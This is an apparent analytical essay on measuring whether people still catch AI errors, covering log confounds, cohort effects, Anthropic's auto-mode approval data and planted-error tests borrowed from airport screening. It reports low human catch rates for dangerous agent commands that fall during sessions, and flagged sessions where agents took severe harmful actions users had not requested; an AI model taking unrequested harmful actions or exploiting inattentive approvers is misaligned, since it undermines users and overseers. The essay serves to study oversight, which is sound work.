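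In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reports an earlier field experiment that varied the AI's overall accuracy, and argues that better AI can reduce people's effort. According to Harvard D3, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés with an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or with no AI. Recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. This fits the rule, since checking a less accurate AI is more worthwhile, but it would also fit if those with better AI had become less vigilant.

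Results on reliability are mixed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found no overall effect of reliability on how often people rejected wrong advice. But when the system was highly transparent, people rejected wrong advice less often if the automation was more reliable.

### Efficient delegation or lost vigilance

Researchers usually define complacency as monitoring less than some normative rate, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring it, so less checking is not enough to establish complacency. The dispute is about how much people ought to check and whether they could still catch errors if needed.

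One side sees less checking as efficient delegation, because checking output that is nearly always right takes time away from cases where people could do more good. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports that one researcher suggests organisations fully automate decisions where AI confidence is high and direct people to harder cases. On this view, the fall in uncaught errors from 4.0% to 1.6% in the opening example is a success, and restoring the old catch rate might not be worth the extra checking.

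The other side argues that habits of trust fail on the rare errors that matter most. A user who has seen hundreds of correct payments may stop reading account numbers without deciding that the risk is acceptable. Skill at checking may also fade without use, as Bainbridge warned. In the recruitment experiment that Collins recounts in *Human-AI collaboration*, people with high-quality AI didn't improve over time, whereas those with lower-quality AI did. This doesn't show that anyone lost skill, but it suggests that good AI may keep people from improving, an effect that a rule for single checks leaves out.

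Skipping checks can be self-reinforcing, because users who get out of practice find fewer errors. In the payments example, a check that finds 60% of errors takes two minutes and saves an average of 3.6. If the user gets out of practice and finds only 30%, the same check saves 1.8 minutes, which is less than it takes. Under the rule, the user should then skip the check, even though the employer might do better by helping the user regain the skill. The Wharton article also reports a proposal to remove AI access periodically so that people stay in practice.

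Efficient delegation is a convincing explanation when errors do little harm and users see the consequences. It is much less convincing for rare, severe errors, because it depends on users knowing which outputs still need attention. Participants in both the video and chatbot experiments were often bad at this.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If people are delegating efficiently, their catch rate should fall mostly for minor errors and change little for severe ones. They should also resume checking when they learn that the stakes or the error rate has risen, and find errors about as well as before. If they have lost vigilance, they should also miss more of the severe errors and be slow to resume checking after a warning. If they have lost skill, they may resume checking promptly but find fewer errors.

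Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to an accurate or an error-prone model for several months. Everyone would then use the same model, with the same errors, on both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. The researchers would tell half of each group the new error rate and leave the other half to notice it themselves. A comparison group that kept working without AI would help separate lost skill from tiredness or boredom.

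The people who had used the accurate model might catch fewer severe errors than the others without a warning, but just as many with one. That would mean they could still check well but didn't know when to. A provider could then help by warning users which tasks its model gets wrong. If the people who had used the accurate model caught fewer errors even with a warning, they would need practice at checking.

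## Separating a decline from changes in tasks, users and products

The share of conversations in which users question an answer can fall even if every user treats every kind of task as before, because the log may contain more tasks that people rarely question, or different people may be using the product. A redesign may also change how users check answers. An analyst has to correct for each of these changes, as well as for better models and changed classifiers.

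### A different mix of tasks

Suppose users question the AI in 35% of conversations about technical help and 15% of conversations about writing. In the first year, 60% of conversations are technical and the rest are about writing. In the second year, only 30% are technical:

- first year: 0.60 × 35% + 0.40 × 15% = 27%
- second year: 0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 15% = 21%

The six-point fall matches the provider's drop from 20% to 14%, even though nobody questions the AI less on either kind of task. The rates in this example are invented, but Biswas and Lin also found scrutiny-heavy conversations more common in technical help than in writing.

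Real task mixes can shift this way within months. According to the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Students in some countries were on winter break during the second sample, and new sign-ups had brought in more casual users. Comparing one January with the next, as the provider did, controls for school holidays but not for the new users.

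Coding was also moving from the chat service to Anthropic's programming interface, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. A sample of chats would lose these technical conversations, even if developers checked the work just as closely after the move. OpenAI's public data on ChatGPT topics similarly leave out enterprise customers and Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical work.

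The usual remedy is standardisation, which means recomputing the rate as if the mix of tasks had stayed fixed. The analyst multiplies each task's new rate by its old share and adds up the results:

standardised rate = Σ (old share of task × new rate for task)

In the example, this gives 0.60 × 35% + 0.40 × 15% = 27% for the second year, so the fall disappears.

If the rates change too, the answer depends on which mix the analyst holds fixed. Suppose the rate for technical help also drops from 35% to 25%. The overall rate then falls by nine points, from 27% to 18%. The standardised fall is six points with the old mix, in which technical help makes up 60% of conversations, and three points with the new mix. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed using the average of the two mixes, which here attributes 4.5 points to less questioning and 4.5 to the change in tasks. A provider should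 choose its method before seeing the results, because switching between the old and new mixes afterwards could double or halve the reported decline.

### Changes within a category

Standardisation only corrects for differences that the categories record. Suppose technical help consists of difficult debugging, where users question the AI 50% of the time, and simple how-to questions, where they do so 20% of the time. An even split gives the 35% in the example. If most of the debugging moves to a coding agent and debugging makes up only a fifth of the remaining technical chats, the rate for technical help falls to 26%. Standardising to the old mix of technical help and writing would give an overall rate of 21.6%. The analyst would report a fall of more than five points, even though users question the AI as often as before on each kind of task.

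A shift toward delegating harder work can hide a real decline in the same way. If debugging instead grows to 80% of technical help, and users question the AI a quarter less often on both kinds of task, the rate for technical help falls only two points, from 35% to 33%.

Narrower categories help, but they may not capture why users scrutinise answers more in some conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin estimated that stable differences between conversations accounted for 20.7% of the variation in whether users scrutinised an answer. Adjusting for the opening topic, the type of request, the length of the answer, the model and a few other features reduced this only to 18.4%. They labelled each conversation's topic from its first message, so a chat that began with a recipe and ended with a tax question would count as cooking throughout.

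Standardisation can also hide a real decline in oversight. Someone who used to write reports with the AI's help, disputing points along the way, may start asking for the whole report at once. If the provider treats these as separate task types, standardisation will count the change as a shift in the task mix, even though the user has given up several chances to catch errors. The raw rate, the standardised rate and the task shares are therefore worth publishing together.

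### New users and users who leave

A change in who uses a product can reverse a trend. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) grouped Reddit users into cohorts by the year of their first post. The average comment became 14% shorter between 2008 and 2014, which could be misread as a drop in effort. Over the same period, the 2008 cohort's comments became 16% longer, and by 2014 every other cohort from before that year was also writing longer comments than in its first year. The overall average fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments and were much larger. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

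Trends in averages can also be misleading when users leave. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average number of posts per active user rose with time since joining because the least active users were leaving, not because people became more active with experience. Those who stayed had posted more from the beginning. People who wrote longer comments, however, tended to leave sooner.

An analyst can't assume that the users who leave are the careless ones. Suppose a product has 50 careful users who question the AI in 25% of conversations and 50 careless users who do so in 5%, so the average is 15%, and no user's behavior changes. If 30 careless users leave, the average rises to 19%. If 30 careful users leave instead, perhaps because they kept finding errors, it falls to 11%.

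The same problem arises within a single session. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes data on how long people look at each item in a social media feed. People who look quickly also tend to have shorter sessions, so slower viewers make up more of the average as time passes. An employer that compared how often staff interrupted an agent in the first and fifth hours of a session could make the same mistake, because only some staff have five-hour sessions. Grouping sessions by length before comparing hours avoids this.

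There is good evidence that new users drive trends in the use of AI assistants. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and compared them with a daily sample of all conversations. The number of messages a user sent per conversation rose by about half in the daily sample but fell slightly over time among people who used the assistant on 11 to 25 days. Changes across the whole population were generally about three times as large as changes within users, and people who joined later behaved differently as soon as they started.

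Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure scrutiny, and their data are more than two years old. Users could also have changed in opposite directions without this showing in the averages. But conversation length affects the rates of questioning and iteration. A provider that saw conversations lengthen in the daily sample might have concluded that its users were learning to engage more, even though the regular users were engaging slightly less.

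### Who agrees to be studied

Public collections of conversations have a further selection effect, because users have to agree to share their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that people who contribute to WildChat know that others will read their conversations, which may change how they behave. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. They also found a surge of requests that looked automated in the later data, with many near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation.

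Potts and Sudhof discovered how much such material can affect a trend in their study of fluency. The two unusual groups that they left out of their main analysis made up 22% of the full sample:

| | Midjourney prompt | Blockman Go chat group |
|---|---|---|
| What it was | Versions of a viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney | Apparently an automated chatbot in a gaming group |
| Conversations in the sample | 4,335 | 1,654 |
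| When they appeared | Before October 2024 | April to July 2025 |
| Most common fluency grade | Moderate (98%) | Minimal (64%) |
| Effect on the trend | Created an apparent decline in moderate fluency | Steepened a rise in minimal fluency |

During the four months in which it appeared, the chat group made up about 40% of the sample, and its minimal-fluency conversations alone made up about a quarter of the sample. An analyst who saw only the totals could easily have concluded that users were becoming passive. When Potts and Sudhof removed the group, minimal fluency still rose, but the increase was smaller and noisier. Removing the Midjourney prompts had a stronger effect, because the apparent decline in moderate fluency depended on them.

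Potts and Sudhof see no single right answer about whether to include these conversations, since both groups reflect real use of the service. A provider measuring human oversight should probably treat the two groups differently. If one operator's software generated the chat-group conversations, they are weak evidence of how individual users check answers, so the main figure should exclude them. People did use the Midjourney prompt, so those conversations belong in the data, but as a separate task type. The provider can look for such groups by searching for near-identical prompts and accounts with extreme volumes, then publish the trend with and without them.

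### A trend based on rated conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few published year-long trends in how much people defer to an AI. It measures "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, give them value judgements that aren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. For example, a user might ask Claude what to say to a partner and send the reply word for word. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

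The paper's main analysis covers 1.5 million ordinary Claude.ai conversations from a single week in December 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the trend comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Near the top of its research summary, Anthropic reports that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing, but it explains only later that this result comes from the feedback sample.

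The difference matters because better models can change what people rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic failures. If a new model halves the complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the potentially disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number of such conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, along with changes in who gives feedback and users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

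They tested whether the mix of topics could explain the rise. High-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the mix cannot fully explain it. This check is useful and works on the same principle as standardisation, but it doesn't rule out a change in what people rate, because complaints about basic failures could also have become rarer within each topic.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it developed gradually over several months. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute it to any single cause. The increase is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that ordinary users were deferring to Claude more often.

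### When the product changes

A product change can leave an analyst with no comparable events to count before and after it. When auto mode became the default in Claude Code in August 2026, its automated check replaced most approval prompts. According to Anthropic, when an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user directly, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

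An automated check that removes safe prompts lowers the approval rate, as rules that allow routine commands do, but its effect can be much larger. Suppose users received 1,000 prompts before the change, 20 of them for risky actions. They rejected ten of the risky requests and 20 of the 980 routine ones, so their approval rate was 97%. If the check then handles all but 30 of the routine requests and users reject each kind of request at the same rate as before, they reject about 11 of the remaining 50. The approval rate drops to 78%, although users are no more attentive than before.

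The remaining prompts also come from a different mix of people. Users who had chosen a different default kept it, and auto mode initially stayed optional for enterprise customers and for those using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud service. The group that still approves actions manually will therefore contain a larger share of users who prefer manual control and companies with their own security policies. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, so approval records from those apps will have the same break.

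Comparing people who chose different modes doesn't remove differences in tasks and users. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode may well have prevented harm, but it was optional at the time, so people who chose it may have had different tasks or working habits. The comparison also includes only flagged sessions.

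The safest approach is to treat approvals before and after August as separate series. A provider that wants a continuous measure needs an event that means the same thing in both modes, such as a user undoing the agent's work or correcting it afterwards. Even these measures could change if auto mode lets the agent take on longer tasks.

### Faster checking with the same catch rate

Interface changes can also make checking more efficient. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, which shows the steps and screenshots of an agent operating a web browser.

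In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed what it did. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. Participants also found the record of the agent's steps long and tiring to read.

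The second study tried three shorter displays. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the list, compared with seven with the flowchart. Some accepted wrong answers because the agent's overall process looked reasonable. Participants used the displays on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

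For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshots and text. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one, and half the answers in each set were wrong:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
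| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. People took 15% less time to catch an error with the new design, so a provider that used checking time as a proxy for oversight would have recorded a decline even though people caught just as many errors.

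The study had only 12 participants, so its results are uncertain and the time saving could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the new interface's explanations by hand, and an automated version might work less well. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because people who are surer of a wrong answer may be less likely to recheck it. A deployment log would record the shorter checking time but not the misplaced confidence.

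### Designs from weakest to strongest

These problems affect some ways of measuring a trend much more than others:

| Design | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated snapshots of all use | Sampling noise, if the samples are large | Changes in tasks, users or the product |
| Snapshots standardised by task | Shifts between recorded task types | Changes within task types, in users or in the product |
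| Cohorts grouped by start date | New users altering the average | Users leaving, new tasks or a changed product |
| The same users on similar tasks | Stable differences between users | Changes in the product or in unrecorded features of tasks |
| Staggered or randomised product changes | Changes that affect both groups equally | Differences between the groups, if assignment isn't random |

Even a simple series of snapshots requires a fixed method. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic sampled more often, added a classifier and reported chat separately from Cowork. The separate figures should make later comparisons easier, because an analyst can follow one product even if others are added to the combined total.

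A single snapshot comparing new and experienced users is not a cohort study. The March edition of the Economic Index, for example, compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged the experienced users' conversations successful about five percentage points more often. The gap fell to three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and was four points after it also adjusted for model, country and type of use.

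People may have improved with practice. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, and that people who did badly may have left before it took its sample. To separate these explanations, it would need to record how each cohort performed when it joined and include the people who later left.

### Following the same users

A stronger design compares people with themselves. For each conversation, let *y* be 1 if the user questions the AI and 0 otherwise. A simple regression is

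*y* = user effect + task effect + product effect + β × months since sign-up + error

The user effect is a separate constant for each person. It accounts for everything about them that stays the same, such as a sceptical temperament or long professional experience. The task effect does the same for each type of task, and the product effect for each version of the product. With these effects included, the coefficient β measures how much the same user's questioning changes per month. A value of −0.005 would mean a fall of half a percentage point per month.

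Suppose one user questions the AI in 30% of conversations and another in 10%. If they have the same number of conversations, the overall rate is 20%. The next year, each user questions the AI at the same rate as before, but the second user has 80% of the conversations. The overall rate falls to 14%, the same drop as the provider's, but the regression gives a β of zero.

Comparing within units can substantially change a result. In Biswas and Lin's data, users who had scrutinised one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinise the next, but the difference was −2.9 points when answers were compared only within the same conversation. Most of the original association came from some conversations being more contentious throughout, so it is weak evidence that questioning is self-reinforcing.

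Their results also illustrate a problem with short histories. Among conversations with at least ten qualifying exchanges, the within-conversation difference was +3.9 points instead of −2.9. Regressions that use a person's previous behaviour to predict their next action are biased when each history is short. The simpler regression above avoids this bias, but it still cannot estimate change from people who appear only once.

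According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, nearly 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation, so tracking the same users over time would describe a small and unusually committed minority. WildChat also identifies people only by a hashed IP address, so it can count one person as several users or a whole office as one. A provider has better account records, though privacy rules may limit how far it can link them.

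β is an average, so if half of users question the AI more and half question it less, β may be zero even though many people are becoming less careful. A provider should therefore report the spread of individual changes as well as the average. It should also check whether people who left had been changing differently from those who stayed, because the user effect only removes constant differences between users.

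### Calendar time, start date and tenure

Even with complete histories, an analyst can't fully separate three influences on a trend. Calendar time affects everyone at once, for instance through news about AI mistakes. Start date captures differences between early and late adopters. Tenure, the time since someone signed up, captures experience and habit. The difficulty is that

tenure = calendar date − start date

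so any two of them determine the third. Suppose each user's questioning rate falls by half a percentage point per month. That could be the effect of experience, or of something that affects all users as the months pass. A particular user gains one month of tenure with every calendar month, so their own history can't distinguish the two.

Adding users who started at different times doesn't fully solve this. If, on the same day, people who joined a year earlier question the AI six points less than newer users, they may have become complacent, or early adopters may always have questioned it less. If a model assigns straight-line effects *a* to tenure, *b* to calendar time and *c* to start date, another model with effects *a* + *k*, *b* − *k* and *c* + *k* makes identical predictions for any value of *k*, so more data won't help.

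The analyst has to add an assumption. One option is to assume that people who join in different months are alike once their tasks and professions are taken into account. This is hard to defend for a growing product, given that later Copilot users behaved differently from earlier ones as soon as they started. Another option is to assume that nothing important changed over a short period with no product releases, so any trend in individual users' behavior reflects experience. This is more plausible over six weeks than over a year, but data from such a short period can reveal only a fairly rapid decline.

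Sudden changes are easier to interpret than gradual ones. If questioning drops in every cohort in the week of a product release, growing experience is an unlikely explanation, because the cohorts have used the product for different lengths of time. A gradual loss of vigilance is much harder to isolate, and it is the kind of decline Bainbridge's account of industrial operators would predict.

### Staggered and randomised changes

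A provider can estimate the effect of a product change by giving it to some users before others. Suppose it adds links to sources for half its users in March and the rest in June. Between February and May, the questioning rate falls from 20% to 15% among users with links, and from 20% to 18% among those still waiting. The estimated effect of the links is

(15% − 20%) − (18% − 20%) = −3 percentage points

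The other two points of the fall occurred in both groups, so the links can't have caused them. This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the links. Random assignment makes that assumption much more credible.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers in August and planned to do the same for enterprise customers within about a month. An analyst could compare how often the two groups undid the agent's work in the meantime, but the period is short, and large companies have different tasks and review procedures. Randomly delaying the new default for some individual accounts would have allowed a fairer comparison.

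Randomly delaying each release for some users could also help to explain a longer trend. If the provider's questioning rate fell by six points over a year and these tests showed that product changes caused four of those points, two would remain to be explained. This calculation assumes that each effect lasts and that the changes don't alter one another's effects. Keeping a random group of users on the old product all year would avoid these assumptions, but it could withhold a safety improvement from those users.

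If the two-point fall persists among the same users on similar tasks after all these steps, the provider has strong evidence that people question the AI less. But they might still catch as many errors, because they may have stopped disputing correct answers or started checking sources outside the chat. The third Microsoft Research study gave the same people both interfaces in a balanced order and found that they spent less time checking with one of them, with no change in errors caught. A better design makes it clearer why a proxy changed, but the provider needs to know which answers were wrong to find out whether the catch rate also changed.

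## Measuring the catch rate directly with planted errors

A deployment log rarely shows which outputs were wrong, so a tester can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in someone's work and recording whether the person catches them. The tester removes each error before it can do harm and tells the person afterwards. Suppose a coding agent asks to run a project's tests, and the software instead displays a command that would delete the project's database. A user who refuses has caught the error. If the user approves, the software discards the fake command and explains that it was a test.

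The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. Someone who approves the command and stops the agent two seconds later has arguably caught the error, so the definition needs a time limit. The tester also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same people refuse requests known to be safe.

Planting errors suits approvals better than chat. Software can withhold a command after a user approves it, but it can't correct a wrong drug dose once a chat user has read it and closed the window. To test chat users, a provider would probably need volunteers working on invented questions.

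### Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August post that gave the 97% approval rate also reports a planted-error test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

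Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval is

13.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053), or about 11.5% to 15.7%

The sampling error is small, so the main uncertainty is whether ordinary users would behave like these testers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they might have approved commands they would block in their own work, such as deleting a database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The catch rate among ordinary users could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

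The test also covered only dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of them, which suggests that most were recognisable as dangerous. The test doesn't measure how often people notice a subtle bug or a false claim.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3%, as users do in everyday work, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 13.6%, the same rate as for dangerous commands, they weren't distinguishing between the two at all.

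A low human catch rate helps Anthropic's case for automated approval, as do the approval rates in the same post, and Anthropic chose the commands and the setting. Having an outside group repeat the test with its own commands would be more informative than using a larger sample.

### Why the catch rate fell during sessions

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the second group. Even if there were only 100, the confidence interval around 5% would be about 2% to 11%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

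Each tester saw only one dangerous command, however, so the comparison is between different people. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and refuse 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% are hasty and refuse 5%. The average refusal rate is 17%. If only the hasty testers get through 50 prompts, the average after that point is 5%, even though no tester has become less attentive.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. A better test would randomly assign each tester to see it at, say, the 10th or the 60th prompt, then compare only those who answered at least 60 prompts. If the early group still caught the command more often, fatigue or habit would be a much more convincing explanation.

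### Wrong suggestions in students' code

Calibrating a log requires planted errors and behavioural records from the same people. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected both from students in a first-year Java course. Their tool, Clover, suggested one line of code at a time as students worked on a programming problem for up to an hour. Some suggestions deliberately conflicted with what the student was trying to do, such as decreasing a counter that should have increased. A student who accepted one failed the check. The analysis covered 55 students.

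Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing the tab key also failed a larger share of the checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Students who waited longer before responding to suggestions tended to fail fewer checks, but that correlation was only −0.26, which is borderline statistically significant for a sample of this size.

The 0.73 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a student who accepts 80% of suggestions without reading them will also accept about 80% of the planted ones. If every student accepted suggestions at random, each at their own rate, the two measures would still be strongly correlated. Ten of the 55 students never accepted a suggestion with the tab key, so they would have passed nearly every check whether or not they read the suggestions.

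The acceptance rate therefore predicts who will let a planted error through, but it doesn't distinguish suggestions accepted after checking from those accepted without checking. Two students might each accept 80% of good suggestions, while one accepts 80% of planted errors and the other accepts 10%. If planted errors are rare, their overall acceptance rates will be almost the same, although only the second student is checking. The difference between how often a person accepts good suggestions and how often they accept planted errors would be a better measure.

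Response time is also ambiguous because, as Hutchison and colleagues point out, a quick response may come from an experienced programmer who recognises a bad suggestion at once. Students who ran their code more often failed more checks, possibly because they accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes. Some may have fixed a planted error minutes after failing the check, so a tester should record eventual catches as well as immediate ones.

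Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement. They report correlations but not how accurately a cut-off would classify people, so a provider couldn't use their results to label, say, anyone who responds within two seconds as inattentive.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport security has used planted errors in live work for many years. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer presses the alarm button, the system shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without it.

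*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The number of images needed to measure one officer depends on the reliability required, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, took 93 images per officer in the first half-year and 189 in the last. For decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the paper recommends at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

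Someone who sees one planted error a month would need almost eight years to see 93. For most AI users, planted errors can therefore measure a group's catch rate but not an individual's.

Buser and colleagues also compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers detected only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. Planted errors can therefore be useful for comparing people or periods even when they overstate how many real errors people catch.

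The average score on planted images also rose over the four years, passing 90%. Officers may have become more skilled or may have started to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two. As scores approached the maximum, the test became worse at distinguishing between officers. Planted errors therefore need to be hard enough that people miss a fair number of them.

The fall within Anthropic's sessions can also be compared with airport data. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) found that detection declined with time on task, especially when officers had more bags to check per minute, but these effects were small compared with the differences between officers. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which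 detection under a high workload fell from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes. That is a much gentler decline than the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's sessions, although the officers were trained for the task and expected to find weapons.

Results have been hard to compare over time even in an established system. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found the American results too incomplete to describe national trends. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no data in 2013. Some had installed new X-ray machines with incompatible software and turned the planted images off for long periods. Officials could also replace images that officers found easy with harder ones, which could lower the average score without anyone getting worse. An AI provider that redesigns its approval prompts or updates its set of planted errors would face the same problems.

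### Rare errors are easier to miss

In visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. Reluctance increased more when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, so the average may be exaggerated.

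Planting errors makes errors more common, which can change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. If one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is dangerous, adding one planted request per 100 makes dangerous requests 11 times as common, while adding one per 1,000 only doubles their frequency. The planting rate should stay the same from year to year, because a cut from one in 100 to one in 1,000 could lower the catch rate by itself.

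Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, directly tested the effect of planting targets. Participants searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. The researchers added extra trials that contained a target and told participants afterwards where it was. In one version, every extra target was the same letter. People then found that letter more often in the ordinary trials, but did not find the other letter more often. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that the extra trials drew people's attention towards shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often.

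If this carries over to AI, planting dangerous deletion commands may make users better at spotting deletions but no better at spotting a leaked password. The measured catch rate would rise, while the rate for other errors stayed the same. A provider can check for this by comparing people who have already seen several planted errors with people seeing their first. Planting errors also may not protect users. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

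Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detections and false alarms. Even with both rates, sensitivity can be hard to measure. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, notes that several studies of X-ray images contradict the equal-spread assumption behind *d′*. An alternative measure is

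*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

where *s* is the ratio of the two spreads, about 0.6 for X-ray images. The choice can change the conclusion. The reviewer with a 60% catch rate and the colleague with 80%, who had the same *d′*, no longer tie: with *s* = 0.6, the reviewer scores 1.2 on *d*ₐ and the colleague 1.5. Nobody has established the right value for people checking AI output, so a provider should publish both rates as well as any combined score.

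### How many planted errors a trend needs

Suppose a provider wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 12%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number of trials needed in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.17 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.17 − 0.12)² ≈ 770

This assumes one planted error per person. Several trials with the same person provide less information than the same number with different people, because some people are more careful than others, so each person's results tend to be similar. With ten trials per person and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, the provider would need about 1,470 trials in each period.

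A large provider could easily plant 770 errors, which would take 770,000 approval prompts at a rate of one error per 1,000 prompts. At that rate, an employer with 100 developers who each answer 50 prompts a day would plant only five errors a day, so one measurement would take 154 working days and test each developer about eight times. Such an employer could measure a large change from year to year, but not a small one from month to month.

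### Calibrating a log with a small sample

Planted errors measure the catch rate directly but take a lot of work, while logs contain a vast number of proxies that are easy to collect. A provider can use a small sample of planted errors to learn how a proxy relates to the catch rate, then apply that relationship to the whole log.

Suppose the provider whose questioning rate fell from 20% to 14% recruits volunteers in the first year and plants one error in each of 1,000 conversations. In 200 of them, the user questioned an answer before the planted error appeared, and 90 of these users caught the error (45%). In the other 800, 80 users caught it (10%). The analyst has to measure questioning before the error appears, because an objection to the error would otherwise count as both questioning, the proxy, and a catch.

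The estimated catch rate for all conversations is

(share with questioning × 45%) + (share without questioning × 10%)

This gives an estimated catch rate of 17.0% for the first year. In the second year, questioning appears in 14% of logged conversations, so the estimate falls to 14.9%. If the relationship between questioning and catching has stayed the same, a six-point drop in questioning corresponds to a drop of about two points in the catch rate.

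The relationship may not stay the same, however. Suppose the provider has also added links to sources, and users who ask no questions now catch 15% of errors because they open the links instead:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, old calibration | Year 2, new calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with questioning | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Catch rate with questioning | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Catch rate without questioning | 10% | 10% | 15% |
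| Estimated overall catch rate | 17.0% | 14.9% | 19.2% |

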